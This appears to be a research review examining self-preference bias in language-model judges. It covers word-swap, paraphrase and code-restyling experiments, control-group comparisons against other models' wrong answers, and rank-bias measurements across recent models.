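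*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides closer evidence that models react to unlikely words as they read. G. and Lindsey gave Llama 3.1 70B a fixed context, added one more token, and measured how uncertain the model was about the next token. The more surprising the added token, the more uncertain the model became. Its uncertainty also rose when they strengthened its internal representation of surprise. They also found that each of five models was more certain when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. This difference was nearly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Two odd words could plausibly disturb this kind of reaction. However, G. and Lindsey did not test judging, and a model's uncertainty about the next word is different from its opinion of an answer's quality.

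### Recognition and preference move together

Before editing any answers, Mahbub and Feng checked whether judges preferred the answers they recognized as their own. Across about 6,700 harmful cases, whether a judge claimed the wrong answer as its own correlated with whether it preferred that answer (r = 0.63). If judges had claimed the wrong answer half the time and preferred it half the time, this correlation would mean that the two choices matched in about 82% of cases.

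The correlation fits the recognition hypothesis, but it would also appear if the causation ran the other way. A judge may call B its own *because* it believes B is correct. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), which Feng co-authored, found good evidence of this. The study put nearly identical questions about authorship and quality to 18 model configurations on four kinds of task. When the models saw two responses at once, differences in how often they preferred their own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they identified it correctly. The models also "recognized" their own text almost perfectly beside that of much weaker models but did worse than chance beside that of stronger ones, as we would expect if they claim whichever text looks better.

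The same paper has evidence that beliefs about authorship matter too. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's text as its own, then had it rank several models' answers to 805 instructions. After this training, it ranked the Qwen model's answers 1.14 places higher on average. A Qwen model trained to claim GPT-OSS 120B's text ranked that text 0.33 places higher. The training had the largest effect when its prompt resembled the judging task, so part of the effect may be a habit of picking a certain kind of text. Causation probably runs in both directions, and a correlation of 0.63 can't show how much runs in each. Changing the text and observing both measures is a better test.

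### Swapping two words

Mahbub and Feng told the rewriter, Llama 3.3 70B, to pick two words in the answer and replace them with synonyms that kept the meaning. It could not pick stop words (such as "the") or words that appeared in the question. Suppose the reason for option B is "He leaves out of shame at losing the farm." The rewriter can't replace "leaves", because the question contains it. It might change "shame" to "embarrassment" and "losing" to "forfeiting". The second swap risks changing the meaning a little, since people usually forfeit things through some fault or rule.

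The rewriter edited only the judge's own answer and left the competitor's alone. All five judges then became more accurate on harmful cases, and their recognition of their own answers fell, especially in the stronger models. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges, each against the original five models:

| Judge | Accuracy on harmful cases, original | After two swaps | Recognition of own answers, original | After two swaps |
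|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.78% | 33.52% | 8.28% | 7.11% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.84% | 32.18% | 66.99% | 65.89% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.28% | 31.43% | 76.23% | 72.94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% | 63.94% | 46.17% | 42.84% |

Harmful self-preference fell for every judge, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. But most of it remained. The edit removed between 4% and 9% of these four judges' harmful choices. Mistral-Small chose its own wrong answer in 66% of harmful cases, down from 73%, and GPT-OSS did so in 69%, down from 72%.

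Some of the gain may also come from excluding inconsistent verdicts, which change with the order of the answers. Suppose a judge is right in 27 of 100 harmful cases and wrong in 73, and the edit makes 19 of the wrong verdicts inconsistent. Excluding those 19 raises accuracy from 27% to 27/81, or 33%, although the judge hasn't switched to the correct answer in any case. Inconsistent verdicts are still better than consistently wrong ones, but the rise in accuracy overstates the improvement.

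### Why preference fell more than recognition

Mistral-Small gained 6.74 points in accuracy while its recognition fell by only 1.17. Kimi-K2 gained 3.34 points in accuracy and lost 1.10 in recognition. For the other two judges, the two changes were about the same size. GPT-OSS gained 3.15 points in accuracy and lost 3.29 in recognition, and GLM-4.5-Air gained 3.38 and lost 3.33.

If the edit worked only by making judges stop recognizing their own answers, accuracy should not rise by more than recognition fell. Even an equal rise would require nearly every lost recognition to reverse a verdict, which is more than a correlation of 0.63 suggests. However, the accuracy figures cover harmful cases, while the recognition figures cover the judge's comparisons overall, so recognition may have fallen further in the harmful cases.

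Mistral-Small's results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis in any case. The model identified its own answer in only 8% of pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing, yet it preferred its own wrong answer in 73% of harmful cases. An ability to correctly identify its own answers therefore doesn't explain this preference.

Asking a judge which answer it wrote may measure the wrong kind of recognition. G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B could report when someone else had supplied the opening of its reply. These reports relied on information outside the internal representations of surprise and uncertainty that they had linked to the model's reaction to its own text. A model might therefore react to its own wording while judging and still fail to identify that wording as its own when asked. The experiment concerned text in the model's own turn, so applying the result to judges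 is a guess.

Familiarity would explain the gap more simply, since an unexpected synonym can make the judge less likely to prefer an answer whether or not it can identify the author. This explanation fits Mistral-Small and Kimi-K2 better than explicit recognition does. An experimenter could test the two explanations by swapping in words to which the judge assigns a *higher* probability than the originals. Harmful self-preference should then rise if familiarity drives it, but still fall if recognition drives it and the swaps disguise the author.

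### Did the swaps make the answers worse?

Mahbub and Feng checked in two main ways whether the judge's answer had lost votes simply because the swaps damaged it.

Judges that had written neither answer also evaluated the same pairs with the same edits. If the word swaps affected verdicts only by making the answers worse, these judges should have reacted about as strongly as the judges that wrote the answers, but they changed their verdicts significantly less. This is good evidence that damage to the answers isn't the whole explanation. However, a third-party judge that already prefers the correct answer can't move any further towards it, so it probably had less room to change than a judge that was choosing its own wrong answer most of the time. The comparison also can't show whether a judge recognizes its own answer or just favors familiar text, because a swapped word should be more unexpected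 to the model that wrote the answer than to another model.

Thirty annotators also compared original and edited versions of 500 answers by five models, without knowing which was which. Five annotators judged each pair, for 2,500 judgments in total, and the researchers found no difference in quality. If all the judgments were independent, a split of 52 to 48 would be just large enough to detect. Judgments of the same pair aren't fully independent, so the real limit is between that and about 54 to 46. Judgments by OpenAI's o3, used as a stand-in for human ones, also indicated a minimal effect. Any average loss of quality must therefore have been small, though a small loss could still change a close verdict.

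Synonyms can, however, distort grades. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) used an automatic text-editing tool to alter student answers before a language model graded them. Synonym replacement made the grades less reliable than any other change tested, including typos, while paraphrasing had little or no effect. The paper describes two cases in which a correct answer lost its mark because the new word changed the meaning or broke the grammar. Students, not language models, wrote the answers, so authorship can't explain the change in grades. The rewriter probably explains the difference from Mahbub and Feng's result. A capable language model that sees the whole answer and changes two words can choose much better replacements than a tool that substitutes words automatically.

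### Other small edits

Mahbub and Feng also tried four swaps instead of two, deliberate spelling errors, and a trained obfuscator called TAROT. They compared the methods by a ratio:

average change in preference when the judge wrote the answer / average change when it did not.

A high ratio means the edit mostly affects judges reading their own text. A low ratio suggests that it affects any reader and so has probably changed the answer's quality. A stronger edit isn't necessarily better by this standard. Four swaps disturb more of the author's wording than two, but give the rewriter twice as many chances to pick a bad synonym. Mahbub and Feng kept two swaps for their main experiment and left finding the best number to later work.

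Spelling errors make the text less predictable for every reader, and a judge may reasonably take them as a sign of carelessness. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, typos also made the grades less reliable.

*TAROT* (2024) takes a more ambitious approach. It starts with a version of GPT-2 that others had trained to simplify text, on the theory that a simpler sentence carries fewer traces of its author, and trains it further with a reward for hiding authorship and keeping the content. Simplification removes information by design, which is a drawback when a judge has to grade the reasoning. For example, if "he leaves partly out of shame" becomes "he leaves because he is ashamed", the judge grades a different argument, because the rewrite no longer says that shame is only part of the reason.

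### When the judge was right all along

All the gains so far are for cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong. In practice, an operator doesn't know which cases those are and has to edit the correct answers too. Mahbub and Feng therefore applied the same two swaps to the judge's correct answers and measured accuracy over both groups together:

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|
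| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six of the nine judges became more accurate, but three of them gained less than half a point. (Mahbub and Feng label the figures "percentage change", which presumably means percentage points.) Of the four added judges, Mistral-Small gained the most on harmful cases but still lost accuracy overall, so the edit must have made it reject some of its own correct answers.

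The total depends on how often the judge is right:

overall change = (share of own answers that are wrong × gain on them) − (share that are right × loss on them).

By the answer key, DeepSeek-V3 won about 66% of its comparisons with other models, so it had roughly two correct answers for every wrong one. If it gained 3 points on the wrong answers, an overall loss of 2.80 would mean that it lost about 5.8 points on the correct ones:

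(0.34 × 3 + 2.80) / 0.66 ≈ 5.8.

A general discount on the judge's own answers would have this effect, helping a weak judge, whose answers are often wrong, and hurting a strong one, whose answers are mostly right. Most of the table fits that pattern. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two smallest judges, gained the most, while DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick lost the most. Kimi-K2 is an exception, a large model that gained 2.34 points. Mahbub and Feng conclude that synonym replacement is stable and preserves justified self-preference. That seems too generous for DeepSeek-V3, which matters because developers usually want their most capable model as the judge.

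Editing both answers might avoid the discount, since neither would be at a disadvantage, but Mahbub and Feng did not test this. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting both answers into one style, which changes far more than two words, cut self-preference by a third to a half.

### Restyling code

Code allows a stricter check on meaning, because an experimenter can run the program before and after the edit. Mahbub and Feng took Python solutions by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which also served as judges, and paired them with solutions by six other models. They kept the cases in which the judge's program was wrong and the competitor's was right. Qwen3-Coder-480B then rewrote the code in a different style, for example by turning an explicit loop into a more compact expression, without changing the comments. The new program had to give the same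 output as the old one on every test case, even where that output was wrong. The researchers discarded the rewrites that failed this check, about 2% of the total.

Across the twelve combinations of judge and competitor, accuracy on harmful cases rose in eight and stayed the same in four. Recognition fell in seven, stayed the same in three and rose in two. Some of the accuracy gains look large, such as Llama 3.3's rise from 22.73% to 54.55% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 66.67% to 83.33% against Llama 3.2 1B.

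However, each combination seems to have contained very few cases. A rise from 66.67% to 83.33% fits a judge going from four correct verdicts out of six to five out of six, and a rise from 22.73% to 54.55% fits 5 and 12 out of 22. The other percentages fit groups of 8 to 43 cases. Pooling these reconstructed counts gives a rise from about 26% to 31% for Llama 3.1 and from about 30% to 46% for Llama 3.3. The pooled cases aren't independent, because one faulty program may appear against several competitors. The result is consistent with the reading experiment but adds only modest support to it.

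Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, ran a larger test on code with newer models. They rewrote both solutions in each pair with a script that followed fixed rules, instead of asking a model to restyle them. The script deleted all comments, docstrings (the short descriptions at the top of a function) and type annotations, renamed local variables to v0, v1 and so on, and standardized the layout. For the five main models, every solution had the same pass or fail result on its tests after these changes.

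To measure self-preference, Barkhordar and Thapa had each pair of solutions judged by the two models that wrote them and by a neutral third model. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Claude's solution 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 chose it 64.2% of the time. None of the other three pairings showed a significant combined self-preference. After normalization, Claude no longer favored its own solution more than Gemini did, choosing it 47.8% of the time compared with Gemini's 48.9%. This comparison covers the 184 pairs that remained after more than a quarter became identical and were dropped.

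Recognition mostly disappeared as well. Before normalization, GPT-5 picked out its own code from pairs with Grok 4 Fast 81.9% of the time. Afterward, it did so 45.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. A trained classifier could still tell the two models' normalized code apart in 93.9% of pairs, so the edit had removed the cues that the untrained judge relied on but left many others. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the main judges, and the newest models might be able to use the remaining cues. Desai and colleagues found those models very good at identifying which developer's model wrote a piece of prose.

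In most pairings, the judges tended to claim the longer solution as their own, whoever had written it, so the original cues had little to do with knowing one's own style. As a result, models that write long programs seemed to recognize themselves, and models that write short ones scored well below chance. Claude Haiku's self-preference has a similar explanation. The judges were told to put correctness first and disregard comments and formatting, but when only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude Haiku chose that one 84% of the time, and 76% of the time when both solutions came from other models. Claude Haiku puts docstrings in 98% of its own solutions to these problems, so a general preference for documented code will usually favour its own.

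## Rewriting a whole answer before judging

After the two-word swaps, Mahbub and Feng tried to remove the difference in style by having the judge reword the competitor's whole answer. They expected harmful self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Their explanation is that once both answers are in the same style, the judge picks the one that matches its own beliefs. That explains why some bias remained but not why it grew, which may be because the rewording weakened the competitor's answer. Experimenters who rewrote both answers, using a third model or a script, have had better results.

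### Judge paraphrasing

The judge's instructions were to paraphrase the competitor's answer and keep its meaning. Its own answer stayed as it was.

In the running example, the judge's reason for B was shame at losing the farm. Suppose the competitor defended C with "He sets off to find his brother, whose letters have stopped." The judge might rewrite this as "He leaves to search for his brother, who no longer writes."

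Both the recognition and the familiarity hypotheses predict that this will help C, which is now in the judge's own words. The judge should also find it harder to pick out the answer it originally wrote, because in a sense it has now written both.

Instead, the judges identified their original answers more often, and their accuracy on harmful cases fell.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges were relying on content. A judge that can't tell two answers apart by style can still identify the one it would have given as its own, and it will probably think that answer is correct too. Feng's (2025) slides, *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, give a real example, a question about how a spaceship in a story was able to navigate an alien cosmos. One model answered that the crew calculated the route, citing their efforts to plot a course, while the other answered that they sighted alien stars.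 No faithful paraphrase can hide that difference, and a judge given the story will form a view on which answer is right.

A control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also suggests that self-preference often doesn't depend on authorship. The experimenters replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge preferred it. On average, preference for the replacement accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. They attribute this to judges being unsure on hard questions. That explanation is not quite the same as shared belief, but neither requires the judge to recognize its own work.

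### Setting style against belief

Mahbub and Feng then tested style and belief against each other by crossing the answers. They paired the option the judge had chosen with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's option with a reason written by the judge. In the example, the judge might now see:

- option B, argued by the competitor: "Losing the farm has humiliated him, and he can't face his neighbours."
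- option C, argued by the judge: "He leaves out of worry for his missing brother."

A judge guided only by belief should still choose B, but one guided by style should switch to C and become more accurate, because C is correct.

The three stronger judges moved towards C. The two weaker ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, instead chose their own wrong option more often once a competitor had argued for it. Mahbub and Feng take the first result to mean that stronger models recognize and prefer their own writing, even against their original choice. They attribute the second to shared belief, with the competitor's reason reinforcing what the weaker judge already believed.

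The second interpretation is hard to accept. The weaker judges had already chosen B before the crossing, so their belief can't explain why they favoured it more afterwards. The crossing changed only who argued for each option. A small model's competitors are mostly stronger than it is and probably argue better, so crossing gives its wrong option a better argument and the correct option a worse one. For a strong judge, crossing usually has the opposite effect. If judges tend to choose the better-argued option, that would explain both results without recognition.

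In a follow-up, the researchers looked only at the three stronger models, whose reasons should be about equally good. The judges still moved towards the option they had argued for, but by less. So the quality of the argument probably explains part of the effect, and recognition or familiarity probably explains the rest. In most cases the stronger judges did not switch, which suggests that their own beliefs usually influenced their choice more than who had worded the argument.

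### Why did the bias grow?

Shared belief has a harder time explaining the rise after judge paraphrasing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, model a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias. If we split that bias into a part due to style and a part due to agreement, the chance that the judge picks its own answer is

P(own answer) = σ(q + s + a), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

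Here q is how much better the judge's own answer is (negative in harmful cases), s is the advantage that answer gets from its style, and a is the advantage it gets because the judge agrees with it. If q = −0.5, s = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the sum is 1.5 and the judge picks its own wrong answer 82% of the time. A perfect match in style sets s to zero, which lowers the sum to 1.0 and the rate to 73%. Agreement keeps the rate high, but for it to rise to 85%, something else would have to add about 0.7 to the sum.

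One possible explanation is that judges give agreement more weight when style no longer influences them. This is closest to what Mahbub and Feng mean when they write that shared belief "takes over", but they don't test it separately from the alternatives.

Another is that the judge damaged the competitor's answer. It had to restate an argument for an option that it had itself rejected, and it might have done so half-heartedly. "He sets off to find his brother" could become "He may be leaving to look for his brother", or the judge could work its own reading in: "Ashamed of losing the farm, he goes to look for his brother." Either version makes C easier to reject. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a formal test for bias of this general kind. If a rewrite T keeps the facts and the logic of an answer, an unbiased judge should on average give it the same score:

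E[score(T(x))] = E[score(x)].

A change in score then counts as bias only if T kept the facts and the logic. Mahbub and Feng checked this for the two-word swaps but report no such check for judge paraphrasing, where the rewriter changed far more of the text and had already taken a side. The control they used for the swaps would apply here too. If judges that had written neither answer also favored C less after the paraphrase, the paraphrase had weakened it.

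The paraphrase may also have removed the competitor's style from C without adding the judge's, since rewriters seem to add little style of their own. C would then have lost whatever had been attractive in the competitor's writing and gained little in return, while B kept all of the judge's usual style. That could explain why harmful self-preference rose. If C had taken on the judge's style, a judge that likes its own style should have liked C more, which would have lowered harmful self-preference. Mahbub and Feng describe the two answers as looking alike but don't report a measurement of how alike they were, such as a classifier's accuracy or the perplexity of each text.

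Formatting can cause the same problem in longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with markdown (markup for headings, bold text and lists). On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. If a rewriter adds or removes formatting in only one of two answers, that change alone may decide the verdict.

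Finally, excluding inconsistent verdicts may have exaggerated the rise, as it may have exaggerated the gains from word swaps. This would happen if rewording C made some correct verdicts inconsistent.

### Rewriting both answers

Chen and colleagues had already tried editing both answers, on open-ended requests instead of reading questions. They took 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, and had pairs of models answer them and judge each other's answers. To separate bias from quality, they compared each judge with a reference panel of other models:

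self-preference = judge's win rate for its own answers − panel's win rate for the same answers.

On a sample of 100 comparisons, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, so it is a usable reference but not a precise one. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in each pair into one style, either "attractive" or "humorous". The researchers removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test, in case it favoured its own rewrites. They single out four results:

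| Judge | Shared style | Self-preference before (points) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The bias fell by about 60% for the two Llama models and by 30% to 40% for the two Qwen models. The largest drop was in a small base model, which was not trained to follow instructions and which few people would use as a judge. The 72B model's bias fell by less than a percentage point, or about four verdicts in 500. Chen and colleagues suggest that the remaining bias may come from content, as Mahbub and Feng would also expect.

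Their check on meaning is weak. They plotted embeddings of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's answers before and after rewriting, and the two sets of points largely overlapped. This shows that the rewritten answers resemble the originals as a group, but not that each rewrite kept its own answer's claims. A joke added to a careful explanation could also easily change how helpful it is.

Several differences might explain why this experiment reduced self-preference while judge paraphrasing raised it. Chen and colleagues rewrote both answers, so any damage affected both sides, and the rewriter had written neither of them. Most of their requests had no single correct answer, so a judge had less to agree or disagree with. They also measured bias across all requests, while Mahbub and Feng looked at questions the judge had already got wrong, where shared belief should be strongest. The experiments differ in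 too many ways to tell which difference matters most. The success of Barkhordar and Thapa's script, which normalized both programs, also supports rewriting both sides.

### Who should do the rewriting?

A judge that has already answered the question is a poor choice of rewriter, because it has to restate an answer it rejected. Having it reword both answers would at least put them through the same process, and would show whether judge paraphrasing failed because only one answer showed signs of rewriting. Neither Mahbub and Feng nor Chen and colleagues tried this.

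The author models could instead reword their own answers, following a common style guide. An author has no reason to weaken its argument and is less likely than another model to misunderstand it. But it may keep its stylistic habits, and a stronger author could improve its argument while rewording it, so the judge would partly reward edits that weren't in the original answer. No one appears to have tested this design for self-preference.

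A third model that wrote neither answer avoids both conflicts of interest if it isn't from the same family as either author. It may still have its own answer to the question. If that answer is also that the character left out of shame, the model could weaken C just as the judge might have. Withholding the story gives it less basis for an answer of its own, but it may then misread a sentence that depends on the story.

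*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in judges that compare pairs of answers, uses a procedure closer to what Mahbub and Feng intended. The judge first answers the question without seeing the candidate answers, which provides a sample of its natural style. GPT-4.1 then rewrites both candidates in that style and is told to ignore anything in the sample that bears on which answer is right. Because the judge doesn't paraphrase either answer itself, using this procedure on the reading questions would separate the effect of shared beliefs from damage done by the judge's paraphrasing. If harmful self-preference still rose, poor paraphrasing by the judge couldn't be the reason.

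An operator must also decide how many rewrites to make, because verdicts can depend on small differences in wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) covers 25 judges and 880 test items, and compares how often a judge repeats its verdict when the request is reworded with how often it does so when the request is identical. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on a task with ordered ratings and by 0.057 on the next most affected. Rewording the answers could plausibly have a similar effect. Making several rewrites of each pair and averaging the verdicts would reduce the influence of any one wording. Chen and colleagues used two styles but reported them separately, so their results don't show what averaging would add.

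Averaging can't correct an error that all the rewrites share. If a judge that agrees with B picks the correct answer, C, in 40% of rewrites, a majority vote over five independent rewrites is right only 32% of the time, because voting strengthens the judge's existing preference. Voting would help if the judge picked C in more than half of rewrites. The spread of verdicts may be more useful than their average, because a three-to-two split shows that the verdict depends on wording and that a person should probably look at the case.

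### What no rewrite can remove

Mahbub and Feng argue that complete elimination of self-preference is impossible, because a judge's verdicts would have to be independent of what it believes to be correct. Having such beliefs is most of a judge's job. When the judge compares B with C, it draws on its own reading of the story as well as on the two reasons:

odds of B over C after reading the reasons = odds before × how strongly the reasons favour B over C.

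Suppose the judge's own reading gives B an 80% chance and C a 10% chance, or odds of 8 to 1 for B. If the two reasons favour C by 4 to 1, the odds are still 2 to 1 for B, and the judge sensibly picks B. A faithful rewrite leaves the strength of the reasons unchanged, so it shouldn't change the verdict. Such a judge would also pass the test in *Inside the Unfair Judge* perfectly while choosing the wrong answer every time.

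Making the judge ignore its own reading would not help either. DeepSeek-V3 would be right in 66% of its comparisons if it always chose its own answer, and in 50% if it guessed.

Mahbub and Feng propose the more modest goal of stopping the judge from relying *too much* on its prior belief. The judge could do this by counting the same evidence twice. Answer B agrees with the judge's reading of the story because it came from that reading. Without this information, the judge may treat B as a second reader's independent opinion and become more confident than it should be. Hiding authorship doesn't prevent this mistake, and a careful judge might do better if it were told which answer was its own.

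A little evidence supports this. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 clinical questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. With the names hidden, each judge placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. Even the models whose answers ranked among the weakest did this, as one would expect if each model believes what it wrote. When the researchers labelled the answers to 200 of the questions with the models' names, the bias fell by an average of 0.094 positions. The decrease is small, and the judges may have been trying to look fair. But if they had favoured their own answers mainly because they knew they had written them, the labels should have increased the bias or left it unchanged.

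## How much judge bias depends on authorship, and what other remedies do

In every harmful case, the judge has already got the question wrong, so it may choose its own answer only because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests this explanation with a control group. In older open models, most of what looked like self-preference also appeared when the judge had no answer of its own to prefer. A test of eight recent models found a bias that hard questions don't explain, but much of it may come from the judge's taste in answers instead of their authorship. Rewriting answers to hide their authorship can therefore remove only part of the problem.

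### A wrong answer by someone else

In the running example, the judge chose option B and the competitor chose C, which is correct. Suppose a third model chose D, which is also wrong. The control replaces the judge's answer with the third model's and asks the judge to compare D with C. If the judge picks D as readily as it picked B, authorship has nothing to do with its mistake. For each question, the researchers calculate

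surplus = P(judge picks its own wrong answer over C) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer over C).

When several other models have also failed the question, they average over those models. They then average the surplus over all questions and test whether the mean is above zero. They use the judge's probability for each option, averaged over both orders, so they don't have to discard inconsistent verdicts.

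They retested three of the five judges that Mahbub and Feng had used on the reading questions. The middle column follows from the other two:

| Judge | Preference for its own wrong answer | Preference for another model's wrong answer | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |

Scout gives 35.3% to its own wrong answers and 28.8% to wrong answers it didn't write, so only 6.5 points, or 18% of the original figure, could depend on authorship. Llama 3.1 8B favors its own wrong answers less than it favors other models' wrong answers.

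How often Scout preferred its own wrong answer depended heavily on which competitor supplied the correct one. The raw rate was 25.4% against Llama 4 Maverick and 52.7% against Llama 3.1 8B, while the surplus stayed between 5.8 and 8.0 points against all four competitors.

Mahbub and Feng found harmful self-preference mainly in their three larger models, but the retest used only one of them, Scout, as a judge. The other two, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, only supplied answers. The paper also reports no results for texts with swapped synonyms or paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether those edits reduce the surplus.

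### How much of the bias remains

The paper applies the control to nine datasets and 16 models, but its summary figures are not entirely consistent. Its main table has 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The surplus is significantly above zero in 28 of them (52%) and zero or negative in 21 (39%, although the figure in the text is 44%). The paper reports 37,448 comparisons in total, but the counts in this table add up to 23,399.

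The best-known figure is that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the control, averaged over 50 of the combinations and excluding four on news summaries. This is a share of the judge's entire preference for its own wrong answers, so it doesn't mean that judges are 10.4% biased. A judge that flipped a coin would score 50% on that preference without any bias. Negative surpluses also offset positive ones in the average.

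Larger judges usually keep more of their measured bias. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5 72B's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 62.0% to a surplus of 19.3 points, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 65.4% to 23.3 points, so about a third remained in each case. Qwen2.5 72B kept 37% of its bias on mathematics and 40% on code, while Llama 3.3 70B kept 23% on code and none on mathematics. Each result comes from only 20 to 63 questions, because strong models make few mistakes.

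The control may exaggerate the difference between large and small judges. Most of the models that can stand in for a strong judge are weaker than it is, so their wrong answers are probably less well argued. This would inflate a strong judge's surplus and push a weak judge's below zero. The judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.85 with those of their stand-ins, so the match is good overall, but it could be poor at the extremes.

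They also repeated the calculation using only the two stand-ins closest in accuracy to each judge. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, the surplus dropped from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5 32B and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only the surplus for Qwen2.5 72B is still more than twice its standard error.

Another of their checks comes closer to isolating authorship. It used only stand-ins that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, so the judge's belief in that answer favoured neither version. Three of the eleven judges still preferred their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. The other eight had a surplus of zero or less. Something in the wording or reasoning must have made a difference for the three large judges. The sizes of these preferences are uncertain, because the averages in these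 checks differ by several points from those the main table implies.

The four combinations on news summaries repeat the early experiments by Panickssery and colleagues with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both judges preferred other models' inferior summaries to their own inferior ones by 18 to 23 points. This undermines the early evidence, but the stand-ins for GPT-4 were newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when they lost to the same competitor.

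### Gold labels and judges that guess

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so experimenters usually rely on the majority opinion of several outside models, known as a *gold label*. Chen and colleagues used such a panel to check Qwen2.5 72B, which judged its own answers better than Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of comparisons. The panel favored Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen had underrated them.

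Gold labels correct for the quality of the answers but not for the competence of the judge. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points of self-preference against Llama 3.1 70B. If a model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time but it judges by guessing, it will give them 50% and score 42 points. The control group suggests that Qwen was guessing, because on the same pairing it gave 49.8% to its own inferior answers and 50.0% to other models' inferior answers.

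The two measures also rank judges differently. Chen and colleagues found little bias in larger models, with only 2.1 points for Qwen2.5 14B, but the control gives that model a surplus of 9.2. Both can be right, because a gold-label score combines two kinds of error:

net bias = (share of own answers that are worse × rate of choosing them) − (share that are better × rate of rejecting them).

A judge that overrates its own bad answers and underrates some of its own good ones can have a net bias near zero, in which case its average scores will look fair despite these errors.

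### Eight recent judges

The control-group study used models from 2025 or earlier. The eight judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, which favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 positions, are more recent. The study's measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote the answer.

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the author was more generous than the others. A model that writes excellent answers gets no bias score for ranking them first if everyone else does too. The table shows the average ranks, which can be worked out from the published win rates:

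| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from the other judges | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

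Guessing on hard questions can't explain most of this bias. A judge that guessed would give its own answers an average rank of 4.5, the middle of the list. That would raise the two Qwen models' answers, so guessing could account for their bias. But the other six judges placed their own answers well above the middle. GPT-5.6 Sol moved its answers from 4.7 to 1.7, whereas guessing would have moved them only to 4.5. Claude Opus 5's bias score is modest only because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so the score could not have exceeded about 1.

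The bias also persisted when the procedure changed. It was 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions when the judges didn't have the list of grading criteria. In 200 simulated consultations with patients it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. The small drop when the researchers named the authors was statistically significant by itself only for Claude Opus 5.

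Rankings and scores can give opposite impressions of a judge. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, evidently because it was even harsher on other models' answers. Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks for this reason.

The other judges' average may be wrong, however, since GPT-5.6 Sol might be right about some merits of its answers that other models miss. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their comparison with physicians, which could help check this.

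### Recognition or taste?

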